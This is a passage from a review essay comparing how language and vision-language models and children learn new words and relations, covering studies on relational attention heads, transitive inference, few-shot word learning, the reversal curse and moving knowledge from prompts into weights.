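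This similarity might not affect a model's answer, so Minegishi and colleagues also changed parts of the calculation, much as Geiger and colleagues recommend. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, each of which separately computes what information to bring in from other parts of the input. Minegishi and colleagues ran a Gemma 4 model on the same choice twice, swapping the positions of the answers the second time. They then copied one head's output from the second run into the first and measured how much the model's preference changed.

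Most heads made almost no difference. One near the end of the network strongly supported the relational match, and one nearer the middle supported the object match. In five other models, a few heads also provided most of the support for the relational match, and the strongest was always in the second half of the network. Minegishi and colleagues describe these as two competing circuits, one for objects and one for relations, but they haven't worked out how the heads in each circuit work together.

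Switching off the relational heads in the Gemma 4 model had very different effects depending on how it answered:

| Relational heads switched off | Relational choices, direct answer | Relational choices, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| The strongest one | 87% | 100% |
| The three strongest | 50% | 100% |

The model needed these heads to choose the relational match directly, but not when it reasoned in words. It must therefore have a second way to reach the same answer, which Minegishi and colleagues have not identified. Switching off these three heads also made the model worse at ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that involve working out a rule from pairs of coloured grids. Switching off three random heads did less harm, so the relational heads seem to be useful for more than this naming task.

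These percentages measure preference rather than correctness, because nothing in the task makes the object match wrong. For most of the nouns a young child learns, matching by object would be the better guess. A model that scores 32% may still be able to recognise the relation, as GPT-5.4-mini's score with step-by-step reasoning suggests.

It is also unclear how relevant the models' results are to child development. Making a model larger is not equivalent to a child growing older, and two learners can change in the same direction for different reasons. The models always saw at least two examples with a shared name, so they would need to be tested with a single example or without a name to find out whether comparison and names help them as they help children.

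### Working out an order

Transitive inference is another test of relational generalisation, and this one has a correct answer. The learner finds out that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats E, then has to say whether B beats D.

A network can pass this test without using any rule about relations. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, explain how this works in simple networks. If a network represents the two items separately, training gives each item a rank, *r*, and the network compares items by subtraction:

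*f*(*j*, *k*) = *r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ

If the result is positive, the network chooses *j*. Suppose training requires a difference of 1 between neighbours. The ranks 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 for A to E satisfy this. Subtracting D's rank from B's gives 1 − (−1) = 2, so the network correctly chooses B. It can do this without having seen the two together because ranks are numbers, which always have a consistent order. Pigeons, rats and monkeys can also pass such tests, and some researchers think they learn something similar to these ranks.

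Exceptions to an ordering make generalisation harder. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, E beats F and F beats G, but C, D and E form a loop in which C beats D, D beats E and E beats C. No set of ranks can represent the loop. A network that uses only ranks gives C, D and E the same rank and gets the loop wrong, though it still correctly predicts that B beats F. A network that stores each pair separately can learn the loop but has no basis for predicting whether B beats F.

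Cheng and Lippl show that networks between these extremes combine the two methods. For a pair in the training data, the result is

*f*(*j*, *k*) = *m* *y* + (1 − *m*)(*r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ)

where *y* is the answer given in training (1 or −1) and *m*, between 0 and 1, is how much the network relies on memory for that pair. For a new pair, it has only the ranks. Some of these networks learn the exception and still generalise correctly. In others, learning the exception distorts the ranks so much that the network gets new pairs wrong. Cheng and Lippl found the same kinds of mistakes in pretrained language models after further training on ordered items, although the models generally did follow the order.

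Learned ranks also don't help with new items. If someone hears that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe, they have no stored ranks for these people and must link the statements to work out that Leo is taller than Zoe. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, call using stored ranks geometric inference and linking statements algebraic inference.

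Items far apart in the order should be easier to compare using stored ranks, because their ranks differ more, but harder to compare by linking statements, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Russin and colleagues taught 40 adults an order of seven items, then tested them on those items from memory and on new items with the relations displayed. As predicted, accuracy rose with distance for the familiar items and fell with distance for the new ones. People also took longer over distant pairs, but only when the items were new.

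Russin and colleagues trained transformers from scratch and found the same two patterns of accuracy in them and in 15 of 18 large language models. The language models answered questions about familiar facts, such as which country has a larger population, and about the heights of people they had only just read about.

Russin and colleagues then disrupted each method separately. Erasing the part of a network's representations that encoded rank made it worse with familiar items but hardly affected answers derived from new statements. Switching off the attention heads that process those statements made the derived answers worse but hardly affected performance with familiar items. A single network can therefore use both methods, with largely separate parts for each.

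Which method a network learns depends on its training. Russin and colleagues trained transformers on 100 different orders of the same items. When a few of the orders were much more common than the rest, the networks memorised those and did badly with new items. When all the orders were equally common, they learned to use the relations given in the input but remembered particular orders poorly. With a mixture of common and rare orders, they learned to do both. This fits the results on meta-learning, where the meanings of words also changed from task to task. Children probably also meet both kinds of order, since elephants are always bigger than mice but the tallest child in the room may change from day to day. Russin and colleagues couldn't control people's experience growing up, so they tested the effect of training only in networks.

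## How well do large pretrained models learn a word from a few examples?

A large language model is trained on thousands of verbs in ordinary sentences before it is given "dax". It therefore has many more examples to generalise from than a network trained only on SCAN, whose training data includes three other verbs that behave like "jump".

Early methods for adding a word to a language model searched for a suitable embedding. The simplest combined the embeddings of the surrounding words, and others adjusted the new embedding by further training on the example sentences. In 2024 Ryan Teehan and colleagues introduced CoLLEGe, which trains a separate transformer to produce the embedding from a few example sentences.

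### Practising with a placeholder

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, introduced a simpler method called Minnow. It gives a model the kind of practice that Lake and Baroni's network had, but with real English sentences:

1. Pick a fairly rare word, such as "ski", and take five sentences that contain it.
2. Replace the word with a placeholder, so that the model reads "Susie learned to ___ last winter" and "People ___ on tall mountains".
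3. Join the five sentences into one sequence, with a marker between them.
4. Train the model to predict this sequence token by token.
5. Do the same with thousands of other words, always using the same placeholder.

If *x*ₖ is the *k*th sentence, the loss for one word is

*L* = −Σₖ log *p*(*x*ₖ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ₋₁)

Each sentence therefore serves as a test question, with the sentences before it as study examples. By the fifth sentence, the model has four examples of the new word in use and has to produce another. As in Lake and Baroni's tasks, it has to infer the word's meaning from the examples.

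Wang and colleagues first trained small transformers, with about 87 million and 103 million weights, from scratch. One set learned from transcripts of adults talking to children, with 7,790 practice words and 5.8 million tokens in total. The other learned from a mixture that included children's books, adult conversation and Wikipedia, with 15,821 practice words and 7.8 million tokens. A child hears roughly 3 to 12 million words a year, so the amount of text is realistic, although the networks could go through it up to 30 times. The networks also trained on ordinary sentences without placeholders.

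The main test used words that were absent from the small networks' training data. The model received four example sentences for each of four new words, then had to identify which word a further sentence contained, based on how probable that sentence was after each set of examples. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. For comparison, Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3, a 2024 model with 8 billion weights, using "dax" for the new word.

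| Model | Speech to children | Mixed text |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained with Minnow | 72% | 77% |
| Llama 3, new word shown as "dax" | 71% | 78% |
| Llama 3, new word deleted | 58% | 70% |
| Llama 3 after Minnow training | 79% | 87% |

The small networks did about as well as Llama 3, which had trained on far more text. But this test is a weak measure of word learning, because Llama 3 did well even when the new word was missing (third row). It could do this because sentences that share a word often share a topic. For example, a sentence about a snowy mountain probably belongs with other sentences about snow, whatever the missing word means.

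A second test removed this clue. The model saw one sentence for each of two new words, such as "A ___ needs two people" for a noun and "She ___ at the group" for a verb. It then had to choose which word fit an unrelated sentence, such as "The colonel ___ us to a hotel". Llama 3 got 64% right, against 50% for guessing, and Minnow training raised this to 83%. This test is better evidence because the model had to carry a word's grammatical category over to a new context after a single example.

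The small networks trained on speech to children told nouns from verbs 84.5% of the time on this test, but verbs from adverbs only 38.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Their small vocabulary may have made the test easier, since they saw many of the words in the test sentences only as a marker for "unknown word".

In Minnow training, Wang and colleagues changed only the embeddings of two special tokens in Llama 3, the placeholder and the marker between sentences, and froze the rest of the model. Llama 3 must therefore already have had most of what it needed to learn words from context, and the training gave it a better signal that a new word was present. Some of the gain may also come from using the placeholder instead of an invented word such as "dax", which a pretrained model may associate with real words that look like it.

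The trained model could also write new sentences and definitions. From one sentence in which a collector examines an antique watch and disappoints its seller by calling it a "swiz", the model defined the word as something not genuine. This is a sensible guess, but it leaves out the intention to deceive, since a swiz is a deception or trick. Another language model, GPT-4o, rated the definitions written after Minnow training better 39% of the time and those written without it better 29% of the time, with the rest tied. Some of the new sentences only reworded the examples or contained errors.

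In Minnow, a model learns one word at a time, and "ski", "skis" and "skiing" count as three different words. So these tests don't show whether a model that learns "wug" can also form "wugs".

### A new noun without an example

Training adjusts the embedding of Minnow's placeholder, but it may not adjust the embedding of a word that never occurs in training. This matters for Cacioli's experiment on overhypotheses. Cacioli trained small transformers, with 3.4 to 25.6 million weights, on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". "Mundi" names a shape that every blicket shares, while "zeppo" and "frell" name a colour and a texture, which vary from one blicket to the next. Each of the 32 such nouns had its own regular shape, so a learner had plenty of evidence that nouns group objects by shape.

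The networks then chose between two shape words to complete a sentence about a noun. They were right 100% of the time for nouns from their training and 50–52% of the time for new nouns. Cacioli concluded that learning to predict the next word had led the networks to memorise examples but not to form an overhypothesis.

The second score doesn't support that conclusion, because the main test gave no example of the new noun. Even someone who knows for certain that all zulls have the same shape can't say what that shape is if they have never seen or read about a zull. In the formal model of overhypotheses, too, the probability of each shape before the first example is how common that shape is overall. A perfect learner would therefore also have scored about 50%. The toddlers who learned to extend names by shape always saw one zup before they had to find another.

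Cacioli also ran a small, more informative test that did include an example. A sentence describing a zull came before the question, and Cacioli measured how highly the network ranked the correct shape word, where 1 is the most probable. The sentence improved the average rank from 5.65 to 4.28. But it helped almost as much when the question was about a different new noun, improving the rank to 4.33. A learner that had the overhypothesis would expect the next zull to share the first one's shape, but would have no reason to expect this of a different kind of object. The networks had apparently only become more likely to repeat a word they had recently seen.

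Even here, the networks may have failed because they couldn't tell the new nouns apart, rather than because they lacked overhypotheses. Training had never adjusted the new nouns' embeddings, and the networks represented them all almost identically. The problem disappeared when Cacioli gave the new nouns the embeddings of trained nouns. A better test would use new nouns that the network can tell apart, give one example, and check whether the network generalises the noun by shape rather than by colour.

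The training sentences may also have encouraged a shortcut, since they followed only a few patterns. In one version, some nouns were defined by texture instead of shape. The networks chose the right texture 98–100% of the time when the sentence followed a familiar pattern, but only 14–24% when given only the noun. Cacioli accepts that more varied text might give different results.

*Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) describes a similar effect of recent words in 45 language models trained on child-sized amounts of text. The models did the opposite of what mutual exclusivity predicts, giving the expected answer on only 2.7 of eight items on average. Familiar nouns in the context made them less likely to predict an invented word, and invented words made them more likely to predict one, regardless of what the context implied.

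### New words from real use

Large language models can tell new words apart much more easily, because most are made of familiar tokens. But when a new word is real, it can be hard to know whether it was in the model's training data. For *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 recent Korean words and estimated when each first appeared, so they could test a model on words that appeared after its training data ended.

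They asked 21 models to define each word, first on its own and then with one sentence that used it. In another task, the models had to choose which of four words filled a gap in a sentence, where guessing would give 25%. These are some of the results for words from after each model's cutoff:

| Model | Training cutoff | Definition, word alone | Definition, with one sentence | Filling the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
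| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 0.1% | 5.3% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 7.1% | 31.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 21.2% | 49.4% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | 25.8% | 51.8% | 94.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 11.2% | 41.8% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | February 2026 | 19.5% | 41.5% | 100% |

One example sentence helped every model a great deal. The newest models didn't score highest on definitions, but each model was tested on a different set of words, and the newest models' sets were small because only 237 words in the whole collection date from 2025 or 2026.

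Korean words often contain clues to their meaning, so the models can define some without help. The word for a sudden awkward silence, for example, keeps one syllable from each of three longer words. Kim and colleagues therefore looked separately at words that a model couldn't define on its own. Given one example sentence, models correctly defined 25.8% of such words that appeared after their training cutoff. They did much better at filling the gap, so a model can often recognise where a new word fits even when it can't say exactly what the word means. This resembles the partial knowledge that children get from fast mapping.

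A score of 40% or 50% for definitions may not be poor. Kim and colleagues counted only fully correct definitions, and a single sentence often fits several meanings. When Medina and colleagues showed adults short clips of parents talking to infants, most clips didn't reveal the missing word either. Korean speakers would need to take the same test to show whether the models learn less from a sentence than people do.

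Knowing a word's meaning also didn't help the models much in working out how it was formed. Kim and colleagues had models choose from six options how certain words had been formed, for example by joining whole words or by shortening them. For words that appeared after the models' training cutoff, commercial models chose correctly 48.5% of the time on average. Adding the correct definition raised this to only 59.3%.

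### New names for pictures

Children often learn a word while looking at the thing it names, and vision-language models can learn in a similar way. MEWL, a test that Guangyuan Jiang and colleagues published in 2023, used scenes in which a new word could have several meanings, and models did far worse than people. However, the test combined shapes and colours that the models already knew.

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make pictures of 90 things: 30 familiar ones, 30 combinations such as a boar crossed with a toaster, and 30 that resembled nothing real. Each had an invented name, even the familiar ones, so a chair became a "blomwich". They then altered the pictures in 11 ways, in up to 20 steps each, which gave 19,176 images. Some alterations only blurred the picture or changed its colours, while others distorted the object's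 shape or removed its parts.

The models tested were GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2-VL 7B, Idefics3 8B and Molmo2 8B. The first four are no longer current, and Molmo2 is newer but small, so the results may not hold for today's best models.

In the naming test, a model saw an object captioned with its invented name among four other captioned pictures. It then saw a version of the same object and had to name it. All five models used the invented name most for entirely new objects and least for familiar ones. GPT-4o Mini tended especially strongly to use the usual names.

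Tür and colleagues compare this to mutual exclusivity, since the models tended not to give a second name to something that already had one. They also describe it as a difficulty in learning names that conflict with earlier knowledge. But "chair" is a good answer when the picture shows a chair. People didn't take the naming test, so it is unclear whether they would have said "blomwich" more often.

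In a second test, thirty adults saw an original picture next to an altered one and rated, from 1 to 7, whether both could have the same invented name. Each of the 800 pairs received three ratings. The models answered the same question.

People's and models' ratings were largely sensitive to the same changes. Both gave the lowest ratings when the object gained or lost parts, and the next lowest when its shape was distorted. Changing the colour or background made little difference to most models' ratings. So the models showed something like the shape bias, even with objects that couldn't have been in their training data.

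The models gave much higher ratings than people did, though. By the tenth step of removing parts or distorting the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3 ("somewhat disagree"), while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. By the last step, people also rated new objects about two points lower than familiar ones, whereas the models rated both much the same.

Tür and colleagues suggest that people think of a familiar kind of thing as having an underlying nature that surface changes can't alter. A simpler explanation may be that people have seen many chairs and know how much chairs can vary, but have seen only one example of the new object. The formal model of overhypotheses could explain this difference, because it lets a learner become surer of a category's limits after seeing more of its members. Neither explanation accounts for why the models don't treat familiar and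 new objects differently.

Some of the models' high ratings may come from a tendency to agree. Tür and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of completely different objects and asked whether they could share a name. The answer should always have been no. The model's most common rating was 3, but it gave a 6 in 30% of cases. For this model, the only one they checked this way, a high rating doesn't always mean that it has extended a word too widely.

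### Where a new word doesn't belong

Someone who learns a word also has to work out which phrases it can appear in. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can make sense of a new word in an unusual phrase and whether they avoid phrases that English speakers avoid.

English speakers can say that someone "drank the bottle", meaning its contents. In the first test, models read four sentences in which someone rinsed and corked a "glempkit", which showed that it was a container. The final sentence said that he "sipped the glempkit". The alternative was a similar passage about a substance called "tropmir", which ended with someone chipping it as if it were a container. Two English speakers found the first kind of passage more natural 94% of the time. Qwen3-32B made the expected choice 85% of the time and GPT-5.4 75%, but some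 smaller models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The larger models had evidently learned what kind of thing the new word named and could adjust its meaning to fit the verb.

The second test concerned adjectives such as "asleep" and "afraid". People say "the cat is asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat". Meaning doesn't seem to explain this, since "sleeping" means almost the same thing and "the sleeping cat" is fine. In 2011 Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg found that people partly extend the restriction to invented adjectives of the same form. Bonial and colleagues gave models pairs such as "asneld", which looks like "asleep", and "blelming", which doesn't. The table shows how often people and models put each kind of adjective before the noun.

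| | Real, like "asleep" | Real, other | Invented, like "asneld" | Invented, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5% | 97.5% | 70% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45% | 72.5% | 35% | 42.5% |

All of these models avoided "the asleep cat" to some extent, but none clearly tended to avoid "the asneld cat". They did detect the resemblance, since they were right nearly every time when Bonial and colleagues asked them directly which invented adjectives belonged with "asleep".

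The comparison with people is imperfect because Boyd and Goldberg's participants produced their own sentences, while most of the models chose which of two written sentences sounded more natural. There were also only 40 pairs, so GPT-5.4's ten-point difference in the wrong direction amounts to four pairs. The safest conclusion is that the models lacked people's preference, rather than having the opposite one.

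Bonial and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning from absence. A speaker has to notice that nobody says "the asleep cat", and they argue that next-word prediction doesn't directly train a model to do this. Yet the models did learn to avoid the phrase with "asleep", but didn't extend the restriction to a new word of the same kind.

The models did slightly better when the restriction was related to meaning. English allows "sold her the book" but not "pulled her the trailer". GPT-5.4 chose the "sold her the book" pattern for 32.5% of invented verbs whose context showed that they meant something like "sell", and for 20% of those that meant something like "pull". The difference was larger for real verbs, at 37.5% against 15%.

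Models may depend on meaning more than people do. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people readily generalised the grammar of an invented verb even when they attached no meaning to it. Language models were consistently worse with passive sentences than with active ones.

Readers can also learn about a new word from the connecting words around it. If an animal can fly even though it is a dax, daxes probably don't usually fly. In *WUGNECTIVES*, Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) tested 17 language models on 8,880 items that used various connecting words to describe invented things. Training models to reason improved their answers for most of the connecting words, but every model struggled with those that signal something contrary to expectation, such as "even though".

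### Many new words at once

Most of these tests introduce one or two new words, but someone starting to learn a language faces hundreds. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, gave models the complete vocabulary and grammar of two invented languages and asked them to translate a sentence from one to the other. A rule might state that the verb comes before the object in the first language and after it in the second. Because the rules determine the right translation, Petty and colleagues could mark each answer right or wrong.

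GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the shortest sentences and smallest grammars. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from hundreds to thousands of rules (counting vocabulary entries), and less sharply as the sentences got longer. It also did worse when verbs in the second language needed endings that verbs in the first didn't have. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models may handle larger grammars.

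Word order, however, made almost no difference. GPT-5 could rearrange a sentence into object-verb-subject order, which fewer than 1% of the world's languages use as their basic order, about as well as it could keep English order. The models' most common mistakes were picking the wrong word from the list, making one up, or leaving a word untranslated. The models were given the rules, so they didn't have to infer them from examples.

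## Does a network keep a word it has learned from context?

Suppose a language model's prompt defines a dax as a small boat with a red sail. The model can immediately use the word in new sentences, such as one about two daxes racing. But the model's weights haven't changed, so the word is lost when the conversation ends.

The model's developers could instead train it on sentences about daxes. This changes the weights, so the model keeps the word. But it may be able to use the word only in ways that resemble the training sentences. For example, it might correctly answer "What is a dax?" but fail to produce "dax" when asked what a small boat with a red sail is called.

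### Training a word into the weights

A network stores everything it knows in the same weights, so training all of them on a few sentences containing a new word can damage what it already knows. Lampinen and McClelland (2017), in *One-shot and few-shot learning of word embeddings*, avoided most of this damage by freezing every weight except the new word's embeddings. They first trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in a collection of over 40,000 sentences, leaving out sentences that contained certain words. Then they trained each missing word's embeddings on up to ten of the omitted sentences for 100 passes.

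They tested 100 words this way, with ten sentences each. On average, the network predicted other sentences containing the word about as well as a network that had trained on all the words from the start. In an earlier test with a few words, its predictions of other text became up to 1% worse, partly because it predicted the new word too often. Mixing in 100 old sentences limited this decline to 0.06%.

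In this network, each word had one embedding for reading it and another for producing it. Most of the improvement came from the embedding for producing the word. The network had learned where the word belonged, but much less about what to expect after reading it. With a single training sentence, changing only the reading embedding had almost no effect.

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) reports that large language models trained on new facts sometimes applied them in unrelated contexts. Two changes to the training method reduced this by 50–95%.

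### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In 30 of the facts the name came first, and in another 30 the description did. The training data included 30 versions of each fact, all in the same order. These are the results for the largest model:

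| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the model had learned a name followed by a description and was then given the description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and extra facts shown in both orders didn't help. Models didn't have this difficulty when the fact was in the prompt.

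GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because Berglund and colleagues didn't know what GPT-4's training data contained, and OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal personal information.

The loss helps explain the failure. When a model trains on a sentence in which A comes before B, the loss includes

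−log *p*(*B* | *A*)

but not −log *p*(*A* | *B*). Nothing in it directly rewards the model for getting from B back to A. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that this matters in a simplified transformer with one layer. Its weights work like a table of scores for getting from one name to another. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the score from Alice to Bob. The score from Bob to Alice is a separate entry, and training leaves it equal to the scores from Bob to all the other wives.

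A learner shouldn't reverse every statement, though, because "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B", as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. For example, the fact that a dax is a boat doesn't mean that every boat is a dax.

### Attempts to fix reversals

One remedy is to train the model on every passage twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping units such as names intact. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that this greatly improved performance on reversals.

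Another is to hide parts of a sentence and have the model fill them in. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two versions of this. In one, a network fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In the other, an ordinary language model reads a sentence with words hidden and then predicts the complete sentence. The table shows how often each got reversals right. Models trained the ordinary way scored close to zero.

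| Facts | Filling in hidden words | Predicting the complete sentence | Never hiding the item asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the networks succeeded only if they had practised producing the item that the reversed question asked for. Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that the networks represented a fact and its reverse quite differently. They found no consistent step from one representation to the other, although their method could detect only linear ones. The networks seem to have learned the fact twice, once in each direction. Models that read text in both directions and fill in hidden words anywhere in it still fail at some reversals, according to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

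Ma and colleagues added sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". This raised the accuracy of a model with a billion weights on reversals from almost zero to about 50%. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single tokens, but only 10% when they were three tokens long. The simpler sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help. The version that worked also trained the model to answer "Alice" to a question about a wife, so the method may be closer to training on reversals than it looks.

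### The same facts in a prompt and in training

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in a long prompt or as finetuning data. With the fictional celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*, the model got almost every reversal right from the prompt and almost none after finetuning.

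With nonsense words, the model still did better when the facts were in the prompt, but by a smaller margin. Given "femp are more dangerous than glon", it had to work out that glon are less dangerous than femp. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the model considerably worse at using the prompt. The large advantage for prompts may depend partly on familiar-looking names, which matters for word learning because a new word may not look familiar.

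Training also worked better when the facts supported one another. The model learned about 110 categories with nonsense names, arranged like real animals and objects. After training, it did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because other facts provided clues. Someone who has read that birds include eagles, and that eagles have wings, has two reasons to think an eagle is a bird. But the model still did better when the facts were in the prompt.

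Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found the opposite in a different kind of test. They gave 18 open models strings of symbols from an artificial grammar, then tested whether they could distinguish new grammatical strings from ones with a single error. Fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, made every model almost perfect. Most models learned less from examples in a prompt, especially when the symbols were rare in their original training data. When the grammar changed, the two methods performed about equally, and both did well only when the change was smallest.

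These results are compatible because the tests measure different abilities. Training is good at finding regularities shared by hundreds of examples, such as a grammar. A reversal requires using one particular fact in a way that the training never did. Understanding "dax" in a new phrase can require both abilities, since the learner needs to know the general pattern of the phrase and the meaning of "dax".

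### One network with both kinds of learning

In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank studied how the two kinds of learning interact. One task places coloured animals on a five-by-five grid. The colour might determine the column and the animal the row. In that case, a learner who knows that the blue elephant is in column 3 and the red alligator is in row 2 can work out that the blue alligator goes in column 3, row 2. A learner studies nine of the 25 coloured animals and then has to place the other 16.

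A transformer trained from scratch learned the nine places but, like the networks trained on SCAN, couldn't place new combinations. Russin, Pavlick and Frank then used the same kind of meta-learning as Lake and Baroni, training another transformer on 12,000 versions of the task, each with the colours and animals in different places. With its weights frozen, this network could place new combinations in versions it hadn't been trained on. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could also do this from nine examples in a prompt, without special training.

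The researchers then let the weights change as the practised network learned a new version. The weights change more when the network's errors are larger. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of *p*, the standard loss pushes that answer's score up in proportion to 1 − *p*. If the examples in the input already let the network give the correct answer a probability of 0.99, the push is only 0.01, compared with 0.90 for a probability of 0.10. So the network stores very little in its weights when it can work out the answer from its input.

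Russin, Pavlick and Frank made this harder by rotating the grid by 45 degrees. Changing either the colour or the animal now changed both the row and the column, so no simple rule was left. The network could no longer learn well from its input. It made large errors and learned by changing its weights instead.

The order of the examples affected the two kinds of learning differently. In an earlier experiment with the ordinary grid, 47 of 58 people could place new combinations after studying one colour and one animal in separate blocks, compared with 36 of 60 who studied the same kinds of examples in mixed order. The network also did better with blocks on this grid. On the rotated grid it did better with mixed examples, because training on one block overwrote what it had learned from the previous one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. When people sort objects into categories, blocks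 help if there is a simple rule and mixing helps if there isn't, but nobody had tested people on the rotated grid.

The network does better when examples come in blocks, but this is weak evidence because all its training tasks came in blocks. The same advantage in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 is more convincing, since nobody trained them to have it.

The researchers also randomly hid some of the study examples from the network. The more they hid, the more errors it made at first. These errors led to larger changes in its weights, so it later remembered the studied places better when there were no examples in the input. In similar experiments, people who had more to keep in mind learned more slowly but remembered more afterwards. The network's memory test covered only places it had studied, so it doesn't show that the network could still combine what it remembered.

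### Fast and slow memory

Brains may reduce this conflict by storing memories in two places. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus quickly records individual experiences, while the neocortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus replays those experiences and the neocortex absorbs them gradually, because rapid changes to the neocortex would damage old memories. Lampinen and McClelland cite this theory as an inspiration for their method, and mixing old sentences with new ones is a simple form of replay.

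Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, suggest that recording whole experiences also lets an animal use them later for a new purpose. In classic experiments, rats explored a maze containing food when they weren't hungry. When they were hungry later, they ran straight to the food.

To test the idea in networks, the researchers trained small transformers on relations between 1,000 invented items and left 200 reversals out of the training data. The networks could reverse a relation in their input but got almost none of the missing 200 right. They did very well once the researchers added a memory that put the original training sentence back into the input, along with a few irrelevant ones. Even with the memory, networks got only about 12% right if their training had never shown a relation in both directions within one passage. A network apparently has to learn how to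 use a memory, just as it has to learn how to use study examples. The memory in this experiment always supplied the right sentence, so the networks never had to search for it.

### Moving knowledge from the prompt into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. If *c* is the prompt, *x* a question and *y* an answer, the training reduces

KL( *p*(*y* | *c*, *x*) ‖ *p*′(*y* | *x*) )

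Here *p* gives the original model's probabilities and *p*′ the new model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much they differ and is zero when they are identical. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines success as the model behaving as if *c* were still in its prompt. Ordinarily, every new prompt needs its own round of training, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes as too slow for interactive use. It proposes training a single system in advance to do the conversion.

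A simpler method is to have the model write its own training data. In Lampinen and Chaudhry's comparison, the model drew conclusions, including reversals, from the facts in its prompt, and was then trained on both the facts and the conclusions. It did about as well as when it had the facts in its prompt, and sometimes better.

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, tested this with 75 invented news items, some of which introduced new words. For example, one defined the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) × *y*, and the models then had to work out the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with at least 3 billion weights usually answered such questions well with the news in the prompt, but poorly after training on the news alone. They did better if they first wrote questions about the news, answered them with the news in the prompt, and were then trained on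 these questions and answers without the news. In mathematics and programming, the larger models then scored close to what they had with the news in the prompt.

The method almost completely failed when the training text repeated the news before each question. Park and colleagues think this is because the news made the answers easy to predict, leaving little error to learn from. Russin, Pavlick and Frank's network had the same problem when its examples were too helpful. The problem could also affect ordinary training, since textbooks usually define a term just before using it.

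### How far the comparison with children goes

Carey's distinction between fast mapping and extended mapping in children's word learning resembles the one between quick recording and gradual absorption. Russin, Pavlick and Frank mention another similarity between children and their own networks. There is some evidence that children struggle with rule-based categories but match adults on categories based on overall resemblance. Likewise, the networks could learn by changing their weights from the start, but had to acquire the ability to learn from examples in the input.

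But a prompt is a poor model of the hippocampus, because the network keeps nothing from it once it is removed. Russin, Pavlick and Frank compare it to working memory, which holds information only while someone is using it. Many of the children who heard "koba" in one short session could still find the object a week later, so they must have stored the word in longer-lasting memory. The added memory in *Latent learning* is more like the hippocampus, but the experimenters decided what it retrieved.

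Children also don't need to have practice questions written for them or to go through a sentence 100 times, although their brains may do something similar through replay. Lampinen and McClelland's result shows that a network can keep a new word without retraining on all its old text, but the researchers had to choose which weights to change and which old sentences to repeat.

It is unclear whether children show the same trade-off between using a word immediately and remembering it. Bion and colleagues found that children who were better at guessing what a new word meant tended to remember it better. This seems to contradict the trade-off, but some children may be better at both. A fairer test would vary how hard it is for the same children to guess a word's meaning at first, then compare how well they remember it later.

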